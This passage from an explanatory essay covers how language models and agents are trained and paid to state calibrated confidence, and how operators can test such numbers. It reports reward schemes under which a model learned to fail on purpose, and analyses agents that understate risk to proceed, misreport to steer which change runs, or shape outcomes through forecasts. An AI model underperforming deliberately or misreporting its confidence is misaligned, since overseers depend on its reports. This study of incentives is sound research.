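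Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a separate program to read Llama-3-8B's internal state, and this program had an error of only 1.9 points on the same questions. Llama-3-8B therefore already contained much of the information about whether its answers were right, and it had to learn to reflect this information in the number it stated.

Damani and colleagues train the answer and the confidence together. Under their reward, a model that answers with a chance p of being right and reports p earns

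p × (1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − p) × p² = p²

on average. This rises with p, so the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. If the reward is instead 1 point for a right answer plus the logarithmic score, the 30% answer earns −0.31 on average, and the deliberately wrong one is better.

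In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several passages, with some of the necessary passages removed. Adding a scoring rule to the reward lowered the calibration error on ordinary HotpotQA questions to 3 percentage points, from 37 when the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 26 points to 10 with almost no change in accuracy.

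The prompt also asked the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number, but the reward accounts for most of the gain. Without this discussion, the model trained with the scoring-rule reward had an error of 9 points on HotpotQA. The model trained only on whether its answers were right or wrong had an error of 34 points, even when asked to discuss its uncertainty.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to fail on purpose when failing increases their reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on similar questions with missing passages. The questions are harder when the missing passages are relevant. The table shows the model's accuracy.

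| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, confidence ignored | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| The same, minus the squared error of the confidence | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 point if right, plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus the squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, an honest attempt scores p(2p − 1) on average, where p is the chance of success, so trying scores better than giving up only if p exceeds 50%. With the logarithmic score, p has to exceed 65%. The model gave up mostly on harder questions, sometimes by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. This might suit someone who wants a model to decline such questions, since the doubled penalty works like a stated threshold of 50%.

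However, we can't reliably predict from the incentives when the failure will occur. On one set of mathematics problems, both vulnerable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on easy questions, about half of which the model could have solved. On another set, the doubled penalty did almost no harm. Damani and colleagues used the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA and still got 59.5% accuracy. Tan and colleagues prevented the failure in their experiments by reducing the logarithmic score to about a fifth of its size.

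Rewards that make honest effort optimal still differ in how much they penalize errors in the reported probability. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. Under the reward in the table's second row, a report 20 points too high or too low reduces the average reward by 0.04. Under the average over equally likely thresholds, a report 20 points too high reduces it by 0.20, and one 20 points too low reduces it by 0.05. These differences wouldn't matter if training always reached the best report, but in practice models trained with the threshold average tended to be less overconfident. However, on one set of mathematics problems, their accuracy on easy questions was 33% instead of 53%, although the reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

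### How well the calibration carries over

Calibration on familiar questions carries over only partly to new ones. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA model on six other question sets. The last three columns give the calibration error in points.

| Questions | Accuracy with their reward | Before training | Trained on right or wrong | Trained with their reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62% | 53 | 37 | 3 |
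| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61% | 37 | 38 | 6 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 42% | 51 | 60 | 16 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 45% | 49 | 61 | 19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 81 | 88 | 34 |

Across the six new sets, the average error is 21 points with their reward, 46 with right-or-wrong training and 40 before any training. This supports the complaint about right-or-wrong grading, but the right-or-wrong reward never scores confidence, so it fails to prevent overconfidence rather than directly rewarding it. The model trained with it states confidence between 85% and 100% almost regardless of the question, which happens to suit CommonsenseQA, where it is right about 90% of the time.

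The model trained with the new reward still tends to state too little confidence on benchmarks it finds easy and too much on those it finds hard. It gets 91% of CommonsenseQA questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 9 of the 30 points of error there. It gets 12% of SimpleQA questions right, so most of the 34 points of error there must come from overconfidence. The model may have learned which confidence levels suited its training questions, about 44% of which it gets right, and adjusted them too little when the difficulty changed.

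The model's confidence carries over to the new sets better as a ranking. On average across these sets, a right answer has a 68% chance of getting a higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50%, the level of chance, after right-or-wrong training. The model still often gives high confidence to several answers that can't all be right. Its average confidences in the different answers to a question add up to about 100% on HotpotQA, but often to more on unfamiliar questions.

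*Rewarding Doubt* reports similarly mixed results. After training on TriviaQA, the model's error on medical exam questions fell from 45 points to 11, but its error on CommonsenseQA was 29 points, about the same as before. The program that read the model's internal state had done slightly better than the trained model on TriviaQA but did worse on both new sets, with errors of 21 points on the medical questions and 48 on CommonsenseQA. This is some evidence for teaching the model to state its own confidence instead of relying on a separate program.

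A model can also become miscalibrated when an event is more or less common than it was in training. Bereket and Leskovec trained and tested on equal numbers of gene pairs with and without a strong effect, although strong effects are rare in the original data. If only 5% of pairs in a new experiment had a strong effect, a report of 50% from the model would correspond to a probability of about 5%.

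None of these experiments used a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the methods work on the much larger models that companies deploy. The experiments also relied on thousands of questions with outcomes that a program could check. An operator who wants to know how likely a database change is to destroy records will rarely have thousands of similar changes with known results, so they would have to rely on calibration the model learned on other questions.

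## Deciding how far to trust a stated confidence

An operator who must decide today whether an agent may change a database can't wait for thousands of results, but she can run several checks that need little data. Some of them may show her, before she acts, that a stated probability is unreliable.

### Six checks in order

1. Ask whether anyone will observe the outcome. If the operator blocks every change with a stated risk of 5% or more, she never learns how many of the blocked changes would have destroyed records. The sign of trouble is a record with outcomes for low reports only. She then has to try the blocked changes on a copy of the database, or pay the agent differently.
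2. Test the agent on known odds, with the same prompt and the same payments as for the real question. If its reports depart from the odds in a regular way, the known-odds correction may help. If they don't rise with the odds, no correction will.
3. Ask for the probability of harm and, in a separate conversation, for the probability of no harm. If they add up to 110% or 90%, at least one of them is wrong.
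4. Repeat the question in other words, without changing the facts. If some answers fall below the operator's threshold and others above it, her decision depends on the phrasing.
5. Compare past reports with outcomes, for the same kind of task and the same version of the agent. If events given 90% happen 60% of the time, she can read 90% as 60%. If successes and failures got the same numbers, relabelling won't help her tell them apart.
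6. Set the threshold last. The costs of the two possible mistakes determine how much risk to accept, and the earlier checks show which reported number corresponds to that risk.

Only the fifth check would detect an agent that repeats known odds perfectly but answers 2% and 98% to every question about databases, however the operator phrases it.

### How models do on the early checks

A test on known odds is easy if the prompt includes them. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models short scenarios with a stated rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, and every model repeated the rate, which shows only that the models can copy a number.

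*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the question doesn't include the odds. Each of eleven models was told a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then guessed the age at death and stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability for any guess. The table shows averages over all the questions for five of the models.

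| Model | Correct probability | Stated probability | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 2.5 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 18.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 26.7 |

The reasoning models did much better than the conversational ones. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question, a failure that no correction can repair. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the correct figure was 9.6%. These models are now old, but an operator can easily give the same test to a newer one.

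Models also fail the complement check. When Cho and Koshiyama left out the rates and asked separately for the probabilities of success and failure, the average sum of the two differed significantly from 100% for all 16 models. It was 117% for GLM-4.7-flash, 110% for GPT-5.4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The total of a model's probabilities for success and failure can't show whether the model is optimistic or pessimistic, although Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% optimism and a total below it pessimism. Answers of 60% for success and 50% for failure add up to 110%, but so do 50% for success and 60% for failure. A model that gave success 80% and failure 20% when the true chances were even would be very optimistic, yet its total would be 100%. The totals do show that a model's answer depends on which outcome it is asked about. If an agent gives harm 20% and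 no harm 90%, the operator has two estimates of the risk, 20% and 10%, and no reason from this check to prefer either. The scenarios also had plausible answers between 20% and 80%, so the results may not apply to risks of a few per cent.

Further training can change the totals. Between the base and chat versions, the total fell from 116% to 100% for Qwen3-14B but rose from 94% to 119% for Llama-3.2-3B, so an operator should repeat the check after every update. She can also add evidence of danger to the question step by step and see whether the stated risk rises, as it should. Five models broke this kind of rule in 27% to 47% of Cho and Koshiyama's tests.

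Some prompts produce no readable number at all, a more basic problem that rewording can reveal. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) counts such cases separately. For prompts that usually did produce a number, the models' stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, which is too large an error for an operator to fix by choosing a better phrase.

### Published calibration results

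An operator without her own record can consult published measurements. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence by its squared error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest squared error, at 0.103 each. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence.

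Squared error rewards accuracy as well as good confidence. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% for every answer would have scored 0.143. Gemini scored better than that, so its confidence carried some information about which answers were right. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 but was right only 70.5% of the time. A constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence added much more information than Gemini's, although this comparison rests on one person.

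The same model can be underconfident on one test and very overconfident on another. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their question types. Scale AI calculates a calibration error from the confidence models state on Humanity's Last Exam. Its results of 18 February 2026, reproduced in the encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, give Opus 4.6 an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 46% and 50 points, and GPT-5 Pro 32% and 49 points. Errors this large at such low accuracy almost certainly come from overconfidence. Part of the error may come from mistakes in the answer key, since a FutureHouse investigation suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

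Michael and colleagues found the same pattern across their six question sets. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones. This happens whenever confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. A good record on routine database changes is therefore weak evidence that a stated confidence about an unusual change can be trusted.

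Calibration training may not make a model's stated confidence reliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions like those in training, but on other questions they tracked how consistent the model's answers were. A mistake that a model makes every time would therefore get high confidence, and asking the question again wouldn't expose it.

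*Blind Spots* (2026) has the most recent figures for agents that carry out tasks. Before starting a task in a computer terminal, models estimated their chance of completing it. On the easier of two task sets, the estimates were too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

How far to trust a stated confidence also depends on how developers score it. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a radiology test with 200 cases, in which models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 or say that they don't know. Radiologists scored 989 of 2,000 possible points, and the best of 16 models scored 758. At high confidence, a right answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number, while "I don't know" scores zero. If lower confidence reduces both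 amounts equally, the scoring rule is linear, and a model that is 55% sure would maximize its expected score by claiming full confidence. In that case, the test penalizes reckless guessing but doesn't reward calibrated numbers.

Anthropic's publications are mostly about honesty in a wider sense. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 assesses honesty among other properties. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) lists measures of how often a model admits it doesn't know something, corrects a false premise, or contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. PCWorld's *Claude Opus 4.8 is learning to say AI’s three hardest words* (2026) reports a similar claim by Anthropic about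 its next model.

These measures concern sincerity and the willingness to admit ignorance. They don't tell an operator how often a stated 90% comes true.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose that delaying a database change costs $500 and losing the records costs $10,000. The operator should block a change when the chance of losing the records is above 5%, because the expected loss then exceeds the cost of the delay.

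Now suppose the agent chooses its report under the quadratic rule, with linear utility and the Prelec weights. For risks below 50%, the agent is paid more if nothing goes wrong, so an agent that believes the risk is p reports 1 − w(1 − p).

| Belief in harm | Reported risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 13.5% |

If the agent's reports are distorted in this way, an alarm set at a reported 5% goes off when the agent believes the risk is about 1%. When the agent believes the risk is 2%, the operator therefore pays $500 to avoid an expected loss of $200. She should set the alarm at a reported 13.5% instead, but only if the second check has shown this distortion in this agent. The choice experiments have not established such weights for any language model.

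An overconfident agent's stated probabilities need the opposite adjustment. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write patches for 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each patch and stated the probability that it was correct, without running any tests.

| Model | Patches that worked | Average stated probability |
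|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Suppose an operator accepts any patch with a stated probability of success of at least 70% and sends the rest to a human reviewer. On average, 72 of every 100 patches fail. The agents gave 72% of these failures a probability of 70% or more, so the operator would accept about 52 faulty patches without review.

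When GPT-5.2-Codex states a 73% chance of success, it implies a 27% risk of failure, but the actual failure rate is 65%. Correcting for decision weights by inverting the Prelec function would make the estimate worse, because it lowers the implied risk to 16%. The operator has to find out which way the agent errs before she corrects anything.

When the second agent was asked to look for bugs, the share of failing patches given a probability of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. With a 70% cutoff for accepting patches, about 32 faulty ones would get through instead of 52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches. Fitting a curve from its stated probabilities to the outcomes reduced the calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug-finding prompt.

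Even then, the operator can't set a threshold that reliably selects the patches that need review. A working patch got a higher probability than a failing one only 58% of the time, so most corrected probabilities must lie close to the 35% average.

A second opinion from another model added little. Before work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

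A change in confidence during the task doesn't reliably predict failure either. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). By contrast, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that several models became more overconfident as they went on.

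Barkan and colleagues also found that models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their own estimates. If so, better estimates would lead to better decisions. But the models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested kept answering even when their stated confidence was far too low to justify risking the penalty, so an operator shouldn't rely on an agent to hold back when its stated confidence is low.

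*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal states contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, almost unrelated to the part that determines stated confidence. Someone with access to those states might be able to use this information to make a better estimate, but most operators see only the output.

### When the agent cares about the event

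Every correction so far assumes that the event matters to the agent only through the payment. This assumption failed for the forecaster with the ice-cream stall, because rain changed what the prize was worth to her.

Tsakas gives the example of Democrats and Republicans, who often report very different probabilities that a given candidate will win. They may believe different things, or each side may exaggerate its own candidate's chances. Measuring a supporter's decision weights on dice can't show which explanation is right, because she doesn't care how the dice fall.

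Insurance can, in principle, remove a financial stake. The forecaster could insure her stall before learning anything about the weather, so that the prize would be worth the same to her on wet and dry days. An operator can't use insurance to offset an agent's trained preference for finishing tasks. That agent may also care more about whether the operator lets it proceed than about whether harm occurs.

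### When a high stated risk stops the action

Suppose the operator allows a change if the stated risk is below 5%, and then pays the agent by the quadratic rule. If she blocks the change, there is no outcome to score, so whether honesty is worthwhile for the agent depends on what she pays it then.

- If she pays nothing for a blocked change, an agent that believes the risk is 10% gets 0 for honesty. It gets about 0.91 on average if it states just under 5%.
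- If she pays the maximum of 1, the agent does best by stating a high risk every time.
- If she pays 0.9525, which is what an honest report of 5% earns on average, a risk-neutral agent does best by reporting on the correct side of 5%. With a belief of 2%, honesty earns 0.98. With a belief of 10%, it earns 0.9525, compared with 0.91 for understating the risk.

The last scheme still gives the agent no reason to be exact about high risks, because reports of 6% and 60% both lead to a block and the same payment. The agent may also understate a risk so that it can proceed. If it believes the risk is 10%, it will state just under 5% when being allowed to proceed is worth more to it than 4.5% of the maximum score. An operator who finds many reports just below her threshold should suspect that the agent gains from proceeding. Decision weights can instead lead the agent to overstate the risk, because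 a blocked change now earns a certain payment. An agent with the Prelec weights would prefer the block whenever it believes the risk is above about 1%.

In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) study the general problem, in which someone asks an expert about several actions and then takes only one. Suppose the operator has to choose between two changes and runs the one with the higher stated chance of success. The agent believes change A has a 70% chance of succeeding and change B has a 5% chance.

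| Average payment for an honest report on the change that runs | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Quadratic rule, minus 1 if the change fails | 0.49 | 0.0025 |

Under the ordinary rule, the agent prefers B because B's failure is easy to predict. The agent can state 5% for B and 0% for A. The operator then runs B, which fails 95% of the time, and nobody tests the false number for A.

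Subtracting 1 when the change fails removes this incentive. The average payment for an honest report becomes the square of the chance of success, so the agent does best by getting the better change run and stating 70% for it. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found this rule, and Damani and colleagues use the same formula to keep a model from giving wrong answers on purpose. The agent can still state any number below 70% for B without reducing its average payment.

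No payment scheme can remove that last freedom if the reports alone determine which action the operator takes. Chen and Kash show that a scheme can make honesty about every action the single best policy if each action always has some chance of being chosen. The operator has to divide the part of the payment that depends on an action's outcome by the chance of choosing that action, so she multiplies it by 100 for a change that had a 1% chance of being run. Such large, rare payments bring back the problem of risk attitudes. She must also sometimes run a change that she expects to fail, which is acceptable on a copy of the database but not on the original.

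Asking several agents in turn, and paying each for improving on the last report, can also reward a false report. Suppose the current reports give change A an 80% chance of success and change B 30%, and the next agent believes the chances are 80% and 75%. Correcting B to 75% earns the agent nothing, because the operator still chooses A. Stating 81% for B makes the operator choose B and earns the agent about 0.20 on average by the formula (Chen and Kash print roughly 0.15). The operator ends up with the slightly worse change and an inflated estimate of its success.

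### Paying with shares in the result

The operator could instead ask the agent to recommend a change and predict its result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that payments rewarding the best recommendation in effect give or sell the agent shares in the project.

Suppose a share pays 1 if the chosen change succeeds, and the price rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the agent buys up to one full share. The agent buys until the price equals the chance of success. If it recommends A, which has a 70% chance, it buys 0.7 of a share and makes an average profit of 0.245. If it recommends B, which has a 5% chance, it buys 0.05 of a share and makes almost nothing. It therefore recommends A, and the amount it buys reveals the 70%.

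This method reveals less than an overseer might want when there are more than two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payments can then give the agent a strict incentive to be honest about only one feature of the result, the operator's expected utility. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would again give the agent a reason to favor actions with predictable results.

Suppose the operator values success at 100, a harmless failure at 0 and lost records at −900. The agent believes its recommended change has a 94.5% chance of success, a 5% chance of harmless failure and a 0.5% chance of losing the records. It could report 90.9%, 9% and 0.1% instead. Both forecasts have an expected utility of 90, so the agent earns the same on average whichever it reports. The operator gets a good recommendation, but the payments give her no reason to trust the 0.1%.

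If she consults several agents, she also mustn't let any of them sell shares they don't own, because an agent that did would profit if the change went badly.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proofs that scoring rules reward honesty assume that a forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption fails when people act on the forecast in ways that make the event more or less likely.

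Suppose an operator publishes an agent's forecast of the chance that a server will be overloaded today, and customers who see a high number rush to finish their work. If the forecast is 0%, the chance of an overload is 10%. Each additional percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.8 percentage points.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of overload | Average quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
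| 0% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.90 |

A forecast of 50% is the only one that matches the chance of an overload it leads to, but it gets the lowest score. The agent does best by stating 0% or 100%. It has no reason to prefer either, although stating 0% leads to an overload on one day in ten and stating 100% leads to one on nine days in ten.

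*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a fixed point as a forecast that remains accurate after its release, and proves that the best-scoring report is generally not a fixed point. If there are two outcomes and a limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, one can design a rule whose best report is as close to a fixed point as desired, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

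*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes solving this by making several forecasters compete. If two agents make forecasts and each receives its own score minus the other's, an outcome that is easier to predict raises both scores, so neither gains from bringing it about. The operator can also keep some forecasts secret until the outcome is known. She can use these to check the agent's calibration because a secret forecast can't cause an overload, though customers can't use it to plan their day.
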